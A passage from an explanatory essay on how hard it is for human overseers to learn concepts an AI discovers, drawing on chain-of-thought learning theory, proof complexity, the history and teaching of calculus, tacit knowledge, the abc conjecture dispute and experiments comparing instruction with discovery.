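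This defeats gradient descent, the usual way of training AI models, if the model sees only final answers. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's settings in whatever direction reduces its average error. But all the possible groups call for almost the same adjustment, so slight noise hides the difference between them. Kim and Suzuki proved that, even with a huge supply of examples, the model would need exponentially many adjustments. (The proof assumes that the noise falls in the worst possible way.)

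Showing the steps breaks the problem into 31 small ones. The teacher pairs up the 32 switches and gives the answer for each pair, then pairs up those 16 answers, and continues until one answer remains. A small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can then learn the rule in a single adjustment if training supplies the correct earlier answers at every step.

In experiments with 100,000 examples, a model trained only on final answers never beat chance. Another model was trained on the steps but had to build on its own earlier answers. It got better at the steps, but its final answers also stayed at chance because the last step is useless until every earlier step is right. The models that solved the problem either received correct earlier answers or filtered out uninformative ones.

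How much the steps help depends on what the learner can already do. Kim and Suzuki note that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret group without any steps, from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of switches. The transformer couldn't use that method because it learned only from errors averaged over all the examples. But the researchers had built in the rule for combining two switches, so it only had to learn which ones to combine.

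Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) treat the question more generally in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their model, a fixed but unknown rule reads everything written so far and adds one symbol. After a set number of steps, the last symbol is the answer. They measure how varied the possible rules are by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible combination of labels. For some sets of rules with a VC dimension of 10, when chains are 1,000 steps long, a learner that has seen fewer than 5,000 final answers can still be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

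When the learner sees the steps, the number of examples it needs grows at most with the logarithm of T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proved that this number doesn't have to grow with T at all. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) then found the smallest number that is enough in general, but its method is too slow to run. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reached the same number for two-symbol alphabets with a simple method, which trains several models on random samples of the data and decides each symbol by a vote among them.

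The number of examples needed stops depending on length because the same rule produces every step, so a chain of 1,000 steps shows that rule 1,000 times. Joshi and colleagues point out that if each step followed a new rule, the number of examples would again grow in proportion to the length. An AI's argument might be like this if it introduced a new idea at every step. The count of examples also leaves out their length. Even with a single rule, each one is 1,000 steps long, which a human reader would notice.

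The larger saving is in computation. One of the bounds in Joshi and colleagues implies that a few thousand final answers contain enough information to identify a 40-bit rule to within 1 per cent error. But the learner still has to find a rule that fits them, which may require something close to the blind search of the lock. Joshi and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn one simple family of rules from final answers alone, assuming that certain well-studied problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem. These rules add up weighted symbols and compare the total with a threshold. If the learner also sees the steps, it can find a rule that fits them efficiently with linear programming.

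The gap is sometimes narrower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that feedback on every step reduces the number of examples needed to learn to verify chains of reasoning by a factor of about 6.7 for 20-step chains and 21.7 for 100-step chains. It also cites a result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that feedback on steps and on outcomes differ by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, if the data cover enough of the possible situations.

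These theories assume that the learner knows in advance what kind of rule to expect and that the teacher's steps are correct. In the general model, the steps must also be the ones that produced the answer. Hanneke and colleagues compare this to learning mathematics from a master by watching the false starts and abandoned approaches as well as reading the finished proofs. The theorems don't cover an explanation composed afterwards, however clear it is.

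A learner may also have to continue after the teacher stops. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a model that sees the first steps of gradient descent on a series of regression problems and must then continue alone on new ones. For problems with 96 unknowns and plenty of data in each, their formula implies that the model learns the true procedure after roughly 96 problems with two steps each, or 32 problems with four steps each. It can then continue correctly past the last step it was shown. With too few demonstrations and too little data, its errors add up or multiply. When each problem came with little data, more demonstrations made long runs worse before making them better.

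### Ideal pupils and real ones

None of these learners is much like a person. The learner in Goldman and Kearns's model keeps track of every candidate and never forgets an example, so two examples can rule out a million rival thresholds. Most people would have trouble remembering the lock's 40 ups and downs until the next day, even though the pattern can be stated briefly. The models also leave out attention, tiredness and motivation, and they count examples or computing steps, which don't convert into hours of study at any fixed rate.

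Perhaps more importantly, the pupil in these models already knows which concepts are possible. If the pupil didn't know that the alarm has a threshold, they would have to allow for any combination of the million settings setting it off. Two examples would then settle only two settings, and the teacher would have to show all million. Knowing about the threshold is thus a prerequisite for the two-example lesson. If the right concept isn't among the pupil's candidates, no set of examples can single it out. The pupil must first acquire a new candidate, and the teaching dimension doesn't measure how hard that is.

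In other ways, people do better than the models allow. Goldman and Kearns do not let the pupil consider why the teacher chose an example, but people do this all the time. Someone who sees two neighbouring settings, one silent and one sounding, will probably guess that there is a threshold between them. People can also ask questions, draw diagrams and borrow ideas from other subjects. Experiments with real pupils are needed to find out how far these abilities make up for a poor memory.

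### Long descriptions and slow ones

Some obstacles would stop even an ideal pupil. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

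A teacher can explain the regular past tense in a sentence, but a pupil has to learn irregular forms such as "went" and "bought" more or less one at a time. Similarly, if part of what an AI model knows is a large collection of unrelated facts, no explanation of that part can be much shorter than the collection. This would be hard to confirm in a given case, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and a teacher who hasn't found a short explanation may have missed one.

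Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one language to the other. For a pupil, prerequisites are much like that translator, a fixed amount of learning that serves every later lesson.

Computing an object from a short description can also take a very long time. The physicist Charles Bennett called this property logical depth. An object is deep if the shortest and nearly shortest programs that produce it run for a very long time. A random string is complex but shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. The tables of perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces are deep. The rules of chess and a method for working backwards from checkmate fit on a few pages, but carrying out the method takes an enormous amount of computation, and the tables fill terabytes.

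Levin devised a measure that combines a program's length and running time. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines it, the score is the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, so a 40-bit program that runs for 2³⁰ steps scores 70. Doubling the running time therefore raises the score by the same amount as adding one bit. This suits someone searching for the program, because each extra bit also doubles the search. But the score is misleading for a pupil, who can read 40 bits in a moment and then has a billion steps to work through. The pupil can do the work, accept someone else's result or look for a shortcut, and a good concept is often such a shortcut.

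### Spelling out a new concept in old terms

Even when a new concept can be explained in familiar terms, the explanation may be too long to use. For example, if each new term's definition uses the previous term twice, then after 30 definitions the last term stands for 2³⁰ (more than a billion) copies of the original term.

Lemmas, the intermediate results that a proof establishes once and then reuses, save work in a similar way. Suppose that the number 1 has some property, and that the property passes from every number to the next. We could show that 1,048,577 has it by taking 1,048,576 steps. Or we could prove that the property passes from any number x to x + 2, use that result twice to show that it passes from x to x + 4, and keep doubling the distance this way. The twentieth lemma shows that the property passes from x to x + 1,048,576, so we can get from 1 to 1,048,577 in one step.

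In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any theorem that can be proved with lemmas in first-order logic can also be proved without them. First-order logic is the standard logic in which statements can generalise about objects but not about properties of objects. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed in 1979 that proofs without lemmas can be far longer. They found series of theorems in which the proofs with lemmas grow slowly, while the shortest proofs without them grow roughly like a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, with one more level for each theorem. The first four towers are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits.

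The philosopher George Boolos gave a single striking example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a function f of two positive whole numbers, which three equations define:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).

They imply that f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Boolos adds the premises that the number 1 has a property D and that if any number has D, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

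Most people who follow the definitions can see that this must be true, but a proof in first-order logic in effect has to work up towards f(5, 5). Ketland (2005) reports in *Some more curious inferences* Boolos's estimate that any such proof in a standard textbook system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. There isn't enough matter in the universe to write that proof down, so not even a computer could check it.

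In second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties and sets, one new concept makes it possible to write the proof in less than a page. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, the next number. N is the set of things that belong to every inductive set. A short argument shows that if x and y are in N, then so is f(x, y). Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too. The things that have D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has D. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) gives a version of the proof that a computer can check, using fourteen lemmas.

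The example also separates finding a concept from using it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, an extension of second-order logic. The programs failed without help. When the researchers supplied definitions of "inductive" and of the property that f(x, y) is in N, the programs found the necessary lemmas themselves and completed the short proof. A single combined definition worked even better, and one program then needed only a few milliseconds. A teacher who supplies a line or two can therefore make a failing search easy, at least for a learner that already knows the logic the definitions are written in.

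Much smaller versions occur in daily life. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof of this, without numbers or sets, would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Yet non-mathematicians found it obvious when he told them that 20 people would have to share 15 handouts. Boolos thought such cases were strong evidence against first-order logic as a model of how people recognise what follows from what. If he was right, people find his inference easy because they already have the concept that makes its proof short.

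Someone would have to teach the concept to an overseer who lacked it, because patience or a faster computer couldn't make up for the gap. In Boolos's case the teaching is quick, since the definition takes a line and the proof a page. The example therefore supports the hope that new concepts are easy to learn, even though it rules out translating the proof into the old terms. But the overseer also has to accept the concept. Boolos's proof assumes that sets like N exist, and Ketland points out that philosophers who deny that sets and numbers exist have no feasible way to verify the conclusion directly. An overseer who learned a new concept from an AI would similarly have to judge whether it was sound, and could not do so by writing everything out in the old terms.

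Nobody knows how often an AI's concepts would be this hard to translate. Statman, Orevkov and Boolos built their examples to be extreme, and many useful concepts can be translated with little added length, as complex numbers can in the theorem about sums of two squares.

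## What calculus and other discoveries cost to find and to teach

Calculus is used to find how fast something is changing at a given moment and how much a changing quantity adds up to. On a graph, these are the steepness of a curve at a point and the area under it. Archimedes could already find some areas in the third century BC, but he needed a new argument for each new curve. For example, he proved that a segment cut from a parabola has four thirds the area of the triangle with the same base and height.

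Progress sped up in the seventeenth century. Pierre de Fermat found the slopes of many curves, Bonaventura Cavalieri compared areas by slicing them into lines, and John Wallis extended the known formulas for area, partly by guesswork. In 1670, Isaac Barrow published a geometric proof that finding areas and finding slopes are opposite operations. Isaac Newton had privately turned such results into a general method in 1665 and 1666, and Gottfried Leibniz found his own version in 1675. Their rules worked for almost any formula, so mathematicians no longer needed a new idea for each new curve.

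Neither Newton nor Leibniz could say exactly why the rules of calculus worked. For example, the curve y = x² has a height of 9 at x = 3. If x increases by a small amount o, the height becomes (3 + o)², or 9 + 6o + o². Dividing the rise, 6o + o², by o gives an average slope of 6 + o. Newton and Leibniz then dropped the leftover o and got the correct slope, 6.

In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley objected that o can't be zero when we divide by it but must be zero when we drop it. He accepted that the answers were right, but argued that this was because two errors cancelled out. Colin Maclaurin's 1742 reply, a treatise of more than 700 pages, proved the main results in the style of the ancient Greeks, but most mathematicians went on using the rules.

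Augustin-Louis Cauchy built the subject on limits in 1821. On his account, the slope is the value that 6 + o approaches as o shrinks. His wording still left room for mistakes, and five years later Niels Abel found exceptions to one of Cauchy's own theorems about infinite sums. Karl Weierstrass, lecturing in Berlin from the late 1850s, removed the idea of motion from the definition. On his account, the slope is 6 if, for every tolerance ε greater than zero, there is a distance δ greater than zero such that 6 + o is within ε of 6 whenever o is within δ of zero but not equal to zero. Here δ can equal ε, because 6 + o differs from 6 by exactly o. This definition never sets o to zero, so Berkeley's objection no longer applies.

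### The bill for calculus

School syllabuses give a fair estimate of T, the time for the lesson itself. The International Baccalaureate's main mathematics course sets aside 28 teaching hours for calculus at standard level and 55 at higher level. The College Board's plan for Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus AB, an American high school course, comes to roughly 120 periods of 45 minutes, or 90 hours. MIT rates its first calculus course at 12 hours a week for 14 weeks, or 168 hours including homework. So a round 200 hours should cover a first course and its homework.

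If a pupil has already spent eleven years on school mathematics at about 180 hours a year, the prerequisites, P, total roughly 2,000 hours.

Nobody recorded the hours people spent discovering calculus, so D is a guess that depends on whom we count. Newton began to study mathematics seriously in 1664 and wrote up his method in October 1666. Two and a half years at 2,000 hours a year is 5,000 hours. A wider count might include thirty seventeenth-century mathematicians who each worked on the problem for ten years. A count from Archimedes to Weierstrass might include three hundred people, also for ten years each.

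| Who counts as a discoverer | D | D compared with the lesson (200 hours) | D compared with lesson and prerequisites (2,200 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton alone | 5,000 hours | 25 times | 2.3 times |
| Thirty mathematicians | 600,000 hours | 3,000 times | 270 times |
| Three hundred, to Weierstrass | 6,000,000 hours | 30,000 times | 2,700 times |

The comparison in the first row is biased against the claim that understanding takes far less effort than discovery, since Newton relied on everyone before him and learned extraordinarily fast. He picked up most of the prerequisites during the same two and a half years, from books by Descartes, Wallis and others. But the row shows how much of the famous ratio comes from counting everybody's work towards the discovery and only one year of the pupil's work towards understanding it. With the wider counts, one pupil's effort is tiny compared with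 the effort of discovery, even if we include all of school mathematics.

Learning calculus takes more time than discovering it did if we add up the hours of all the students. More than 400,000 people take an AP Calculus exam each year. If each spends 200 hours on the subject, together they spend 80 million hours, over thirteen times the largest guess for D. This total would matter to a society that wanted most of its citizens to understand an AI's concepts, though a company that needs only a few dozen overseers can ignore it.

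### Who made the lesson short

The 200-hour lesson didn't exist when Newton and Leibniz finished developing calculus. Newton kept his method in manuscripts for decades and presented most of the *Principia* (1687), his book on motion and gravity, in the language of classical geometry. The philosopher John Locke couldn't follow the mathematics. According to a story from Newton's follower John Desaguliers, Locke asked the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens whether the propositions were sound, and accepted them when Huygens said yes.

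Leibniz published his rules of calculus in 1684, in six pages with hardly any justification. Johann Bernoulli, one of the best mathematicians in Europe, later described the paper as more of a riddle than an explanation. He boasted that he and his brother Jakob had understood it in only a few days. But Jakob had written to Leibniz for help in 1687, and Leibniz, who was travelling, took three years to reply.

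The first calculus textbook, published by the Marquis de l'Hôpital in 1696, was based largely on private lessons from Johann Bernoulli. L'Hôpital, a wealthy French nobleman, had hired Bernoulli to teach him in 1691 and later paid him 300 livres a year to keep sending discoveries. The book let other people learn calculus without hiring a tutor.

Later writers changed what pupils had to learn. Leonhard Euler's textbooks, from 1748 onwards, put functions at the centre in place of curves, so that a reader could calculate with formulas and needed much less geometry. Notation helped as well. If a balloon's volume V depends on its radius r, and the radius depends on the time t, then in Leibniz's notation

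dV/dt = dV/dr × dr/dt.

In Leibniz's notation, the chain rule looks like cancelling a fraction, which makes it easier for pupils to remember. Newton's notation, a dot over a letter, lacks this resemblance. British mathematicians kept the dots for more than a century, until a group of Cambridge students that included Charles Babbage campaigned for the Leibniz notation used on the Continent and published a translation of a French textbook in 1816.

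Teaching also led to some of the deepest work in calculus. Cauchy wrote his 1821 book for engineering students in Paris. When Richard Dedekind lectured on calculus in Zurich in 1858, he was embarrassed that he could justify a basic fact about limits only with a picture. He worked out a precise definition of the real numbers that autumn and published it in 1872. Such work could count as either D or E, the effort of making an explanation. Olah and Carter's warning that a good explanation may take as much work as the original discovery fits calculus well.

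Calculus is now taught in nearly the reverse of the order in which it was discovered. Historically, areas came first, then slopes, functions and limits. Within a few weeks of starting a modern course, a pupil can find the slope of x² at 3 with a one-line rule. Bringing down the power and reducing it by one gives 2x, which is 6 at x = 3.

Anyone who learns a concept from its first explanation is therefore in a position closer to Jakob Bernoulli's in 1687 than to a pupil's today. An AI might do the expositors' work itself, and much faster, since it wouldn't have to wait three years for a letter. But the expositors also learned from generations of confused pupils, and the calculus case offers no evidence about how much anyone can speed up that learning.

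### What students take away

Pupils gain less understanding from the 200 hours than the ratio suggests. Many who can produce the answer 6 couldn't answer Berkeley's criticism. In terms of the four levels of understanding, they can use the rule on familiar problems but can't judge whether it is sound. Most eighteenth-century mathematicians couldn't either, though they could extend the subject brilliantly.

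Physics teachers were the first to measure the problem on a large scale. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a test with about thirty multiple-choice questions on force and motion that require no calculation. The wrong options come from beliefs that students hold. One question concerns a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. Newton's third law implies that each pushes on the other equally hard, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck pushes harder. When Eric Mazur gave the test at Harvard, a student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught or her own way of thinking.

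The test measures the third level, using a concept on new cases, because students must work out for themselves which law applies. Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun later suggested 60 per cent as the score at which a student is beginning to think in Newton's terms, and 85 per cent as the score for mastery.

Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who had taken this test or an earlier version before and after the course. To compare classes that started at different levels, he used the normalised gain, the fraction of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

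g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

The 14 courses that relied on lectures averaged a gain of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students regularly worked through questions and got immediate feedback, which Hake called interactive engagement, averaged 0.48. A class that began at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent after a lecture course and 69 per cent after an interactive one. No course in the survey reached a gain of 0.7.

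Hake had asked teachers to send in their results, and those with poor results may not have done so, particularly if they had put effort into a new method. Students also weren't randomly assigned to courses, as they have been in later experiments. The low gains after lectures are harder to dismiss, because selective reporting would have made them look better than they were. Lecturers had explained correct ideas to students who had mostly passed the prerequisites, yet most of the possible improvement didn't happen.

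Jerome Epstein led the design of a similar test for calculus. It has 22 multiple-choice questions on slopes and rates of change, according to *Calculus Concept Inventory* (2009), an article in Continuum, the newsletter of the University of Michigan's mathematics department. Epstein (2013), in *The Calculus Concept Inventory*, reported that most lecture classes gained less than 0.25. The Michigan department, which had long trained its instructors in interactive teaching, gave the test to its own students, and its 51 classes had an average gain of 0.35. With that gain, a class that began at 30 per cent would finish at about 55 per cent.

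Epstein's test is also meant to measure whether students can use concepts, but in a narrower range of situations. For example, a student might have to recognise that a tank can be filling while the rate at which it fills is falling. Students don't have to find the flaw in an argument, so the test can't show whether they could judge a proof. They also don't have to extend anything. The test is weaker than the physics test, too. Jim Gleason and colleagues later analysed students' answers statistically and concluded that it falls short of the usual standards for educational tests and that the field needs a new one.

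Overseers would presumably be more able and motivated than the average first-year student. But the inventory results are a reason for caution in setting T, because many students can finish a course on time and do well in the exam without being able to apply its central idea to a truck and a car.

### How short lessons add up

Learning even a well-taught subject takes up part of a career. If reaching the frontier of a field takes forty lessons of 200 hours each, and each builds on the one before, a newcomer needs 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time study. Every later discovery that becomes a prerequisite adds to the total.

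The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that inventors can respond by studying longer or learning a narrower field, and that both leave each inventor able to do less alone. The microprocessor is one of his examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

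Jones tested the argument on American patents, using public records to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. Solo inventors became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

He also compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Deeper areas had larger teams and narrower specialists. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement devices 1.41. But inventors in nearly every field started at about 29. Jones's explanation is that people won't enter a field that demands many more years of study unless it pays more, so those in deep fields learn a thinner slice of them. (The records covered only a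 quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.)

Rising ages and growing teams could have other causes, such as cheaper travel or changes in how companies assign credit. The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a sharper test because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of work that had been hard to get. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in only some areas. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis (2016) found that teams afterwards grew more in the areas where the Soviet contribution had been large, as Jones's theory predicts.

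Jones, Reedy and Weinberg (2014), in *Age and scientific genius*, reviewed evidence that the average age at which scientists make great contributions has risen substantially since the early twentieth century. The rise wasn't steady. Jones and Weinberg had found in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning work in physics by people aged 30 or younger peaked at 31 per cent in 1923, while quantum mechanics was taking shape. They attribute this to the new theory making much of the older learning less useful, which left young physicists with less to catch up on. A new concept can therefore reduce what people need to learn first, though it can also add to it.

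If an AI's concepts mostly accumulate, Jones's results suggest that overseers would cope by dividing them up. Each person could still learn a share in a reasonable time, but covering the field would take more people, and someone would have to judge work that depends on several shares.

### What the written papers left out

The difficulty so far has been the amount to learn, but the sociologist Harry Collins found a case in which the learners had the background and the published instructions and still failed. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, and several British laboratories set out to build their own.

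Collins interviewed the scientists and published the results in 1974. No laboratory had got a laser working from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Talking to somebody who knew the design well but had never built one didn't help, and even direct contact with people who had a working laser didn't guarantee success.

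The papers lacked some surprisingly simple information, such as the need for short wires between the laser's capacitor and its electrodes. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, so a builder could follow it exactly and end up with a laser that didn't work. Experienced builders often had short wires because they had copied the layout of a working machine, but they didn't know that the length mattered, so they couldn't tell newcomers, who didn't know to ask.

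Collins calls such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning that people can use it but can't put all of it into words. He later described a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing, and Western laboratories couldn't reproduce the result for about twenty years. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after working side by side with a member of the Moscow team.

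These cases count against any estimate of T that assumes a written explanation is enough. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because the British physicists already understood why a TEA laser works but couldn't make one. Nobody mistook a failure for a success, since a laser either fires or doesn't. Once someone discovers that the wires must be short, anyone can pass that on in a sentence. It remains unclear how much of an expert's tacit knowledge can be put into words like this and how much people can learn only through practice.

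### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

A published mathematical proof is supposed to contain the whole argument. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, that he said proved the abc conjecture. Fourteen years later, most experts in the area still don't accept the proof.

The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor, and the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is 30. Here c is larger than the product, which is unusual. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

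Mochizuki's papers introduce inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which has a large vocabulary of its own and rests on some twenty years of his earlier work. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading experts in neighbouring fields, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing it with him. They concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there is no proof, and placed the error in the step that leads to Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

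Their objection comes down to a factor in one inequality. The proof concerns a quantity h, which grows with the size of a, b and c, and a quantity d, which depends on the primes involved. It has to show that h can't be much larger than d. The argument also uses a prime number ℓ, which we can set to 11 for illustration. Leaving out small corrections, Mochizuki's inequality is then

−h/22 ≤ 3d − h/2.

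Moving the terms in h to one side gives h ≤ 6.6d, which is the kind of limit he needs. The h/2 on the right comes from averaging terms multiplied by 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the squares of the numbers from 1 to 5. Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning doesn't justify these multipliers. Without them, the inequality becomes

−h/22 ≤ 3d − h/22.

The terms in h cancel and leave 0 ≤ 3d, which is true but says nothing about h.

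Scholze and Stix reached this conclusion by treating several copies of the same mathematical objects as identical, though Mochizuki's theory keeps them apart. He replied that the theory depends on the separation and that they had misunderstood it. They answered that, in a week of discussion, he had been unable to explain why they couldn't treat the copies as identical. A journal based at Mochizuki's institute published his papers in 2021, but this changed few minds. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, calls the objection mathematically false and Mochizuki's proof incomplete, and offers his own work as the repair.

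In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) blames two vicious circles for the failure to communicate. When he tells mathematicians that the disputed logic is simple, they feel insulted or can't believe such a simple argument could prove so much. He then advises them to study the papers in detail, but they won't do that much work without some confidence that the theory is correct, which they can gain only by doing the work. The second circle would trouble any learner who faces a large P and doubts the teacher.

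He hopes a formal version in Lean will break both circles, and he values it more for communicating the argument than for checking it. His plan has five stages. In April 2026 his group was early in the first, which covers the disputed step. The group had written skeleton code for the last part of that step but didn't consider it ready to make public.

A separate group is trying to formalise the theory without taking sides. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that in July 2026, nearly two years after the project's full launch, many members still found the step to Corollary 3.12 unclear. In particular, the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations are equivalent, though Mochizuki treats the equivalence as trivial. The group was still discussing the theory with him, and it suspended judgment because it couldn't tell whether the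 gap was in the proof or in its own understanding. In his blog post *Some Notes on AI*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes that the few people who believe the proof have been unable to explain the disputed step to anyone else, including those trying to formalise it.

We can count this as a case where understanding was extremely difficult only if the proof is correct. If the step fails, nobody can come to see why it holds, however long they study, and the experts who couldn't follow it were judging it well. Fourteen years of confusion are consistent with either possibility, so until someone settles the matter, we can't use the case to judge how hard it is to convey a correct idea. It does show that capable people can spend years on an explanation without finding out whether the fault is theirs.

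A proof of the abc conjecture by another route wouldn't show whether Mochizuki's argument is correct. His argument could be wrong even if the conjecture is true, as Kempe's was for the four-colour theorem. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working heavily with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and a list of other famous problems. The next day, Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026) reported that the first release consisted of 41 Lean files that state the results, with placeholders where the proofs will go. To find out whether Mochizuki's own argument works, someone would have to complete its formal version or show exactly where it fails.

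## Experiments comparing instruction with discovery

Psychologists have compared instruction with discovery using small ideas, because the discovery of something as large as calculus can't be repeated as an experiment. They choose an idea that a group of learners lacks, explain it to some of them, and leave the others to discover it.

Most of these experiments give both groups similar amounts of time and then compare test scores. Researchers usually report the difference as an effect size, d, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If d is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the better group outscores about 69 per cent of the other group. To compare D with T, we would want to know how much longer the lower-scoring group would need to catch up. Effect sizes don't measure this,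 but the published numbers from a few experiments allow a rough estimate.

### Worked examples

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper published a set of experiments on algebra. A typical problem of this kind is to solve c(a + b) = f for a. A pupil who knows a method divides by c to get a + b = f/c, then subtracts b. A pupil who doesn't might start by multiplying out the bracket, and has to work out after each move whether it helped.

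Some pupils in their ninth year of school solved pairs of similar problems. Others studied a written solution to the first problem in each pair and solved only the second. The pupils who studied solutions finished the practice in about a sixth of the time. On a later test of similar problems, they took little more than half as long as the others and made fewer mistakes.

In his notes on the paper, the software designer Andy Matuschak says it was inspired partly by chess research suggesting that experts rely heavily on patterns they have learned to recognise, and partly by evidence that searching for a solution slows learning. Sweller later argued that search takes up most of a person's working memory, so a pupil can solve a problem without noticing the pattern that would make the next one easy.

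The benefit didn't extend to problems with a different structure. The pupils could use the method on near copies of the examples, which is well short of using a concept on new cases. They also already knew the rules of algebra and only had to learn when to apply them, so the sixfold saving was in practice more than in discovery.

### Designing a fair experiment

Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, used the idea that a fair experiment changes only one thing at a time, which children are less likely to know already. If a golf ball on a steep, smooth ramp rolls further than a rubber ball on a shallow, rough one, nobody can tell whether the ball, the slope or the surface made the difference.

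The participants were 112 children aged 8 to 10, who each began by designing four experiments with balls and ramps. The researchers had randomly assigned them to two groups, each with 52 children, not counting the eight who got all four experiments right. In one group, the experimenter set up good and bad experiments, asked the children whether each one would let them be sure what had made the difference, and explained the answer. Children in the other group kept designing their own experiments without feedback.

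Every child then designed four more. In the taught group, 40 of the 52 children mastered the method, getting at least three right, compared with 12 of the 52 who worked alone. Teaching was therefore about three times as effective, a ratio far below the thousands in the estimates for calculus. But the experimenter had already done much of the discoverer's work for the children working alone, by giving them suitable equipment and telling them which questions to investigate.

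A week later, another experimenter, who didn't know which children had been taught, asked them all to criticise two posters about badly flawed experiments. One of the experiments compared the memories of boys and girls. The children were scored on how many valid criticisms they made, so this tested how well they judged other people's work.

| | Mastered the method | Didn't master it | Whole group |
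|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 12.5 (40 children) | 8.2 (12 children) | 11.5 |
| Worked alone | 13.8 (12 children) | 9.1 (40 children) | 10.2 |

Klahr and Nigam conclude that it doesn't matter how children reach mastery, since those who had mastered the method did about equally well either way. But only 12 children mastered the method alone, which is too few to detect a moderate difference, and they were probably among the ablest in their group. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the children in each who mastered the method. The last column, calculated from the other figures, compares the whole groups and puts the taught group ahead by just 1.3 criticisms. Teaching more than tripled the number of children who could design a fair experiment, but it did much less for their ability to find fault with someone else's experiment.

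Critics objected that one short session is too little time for discovery, because children who meet such problems repeatedly over a longer period do learn to control variables without instruction. This may be a good argument about how to run a classroom, but it also implies that discovery takes longer than instruction.

### Unaided and guided discovery

In *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) combined the results of 164 studies. They separated unaided discovery, in which learners get no guidance or feedback, from guided discovery, in which a teacher helps them or asks them to explain their thinking.

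Learners who were taught explicitly scored an average of 0.38 standard deviations higher than those left to discover the material unaided, so the average taught learner outscored about 65 per cent of the unaided learners. The gap was 0.63 when the teaching consisted of worked examples. It was smaller for adults (0.26) than for adolescents (0.53), and only 0.16 in mathematics.

Selective publication may have inflated these figures. The average gap was 0.67 in the leading journals and 0.24 in the others. The only unpublished study in the collection found almost no difference, though a single study is weak evidence. Alfieri and colleagues calculate that more than 3,500 unpublished studies with null results would be needed to cancel the overall finding.

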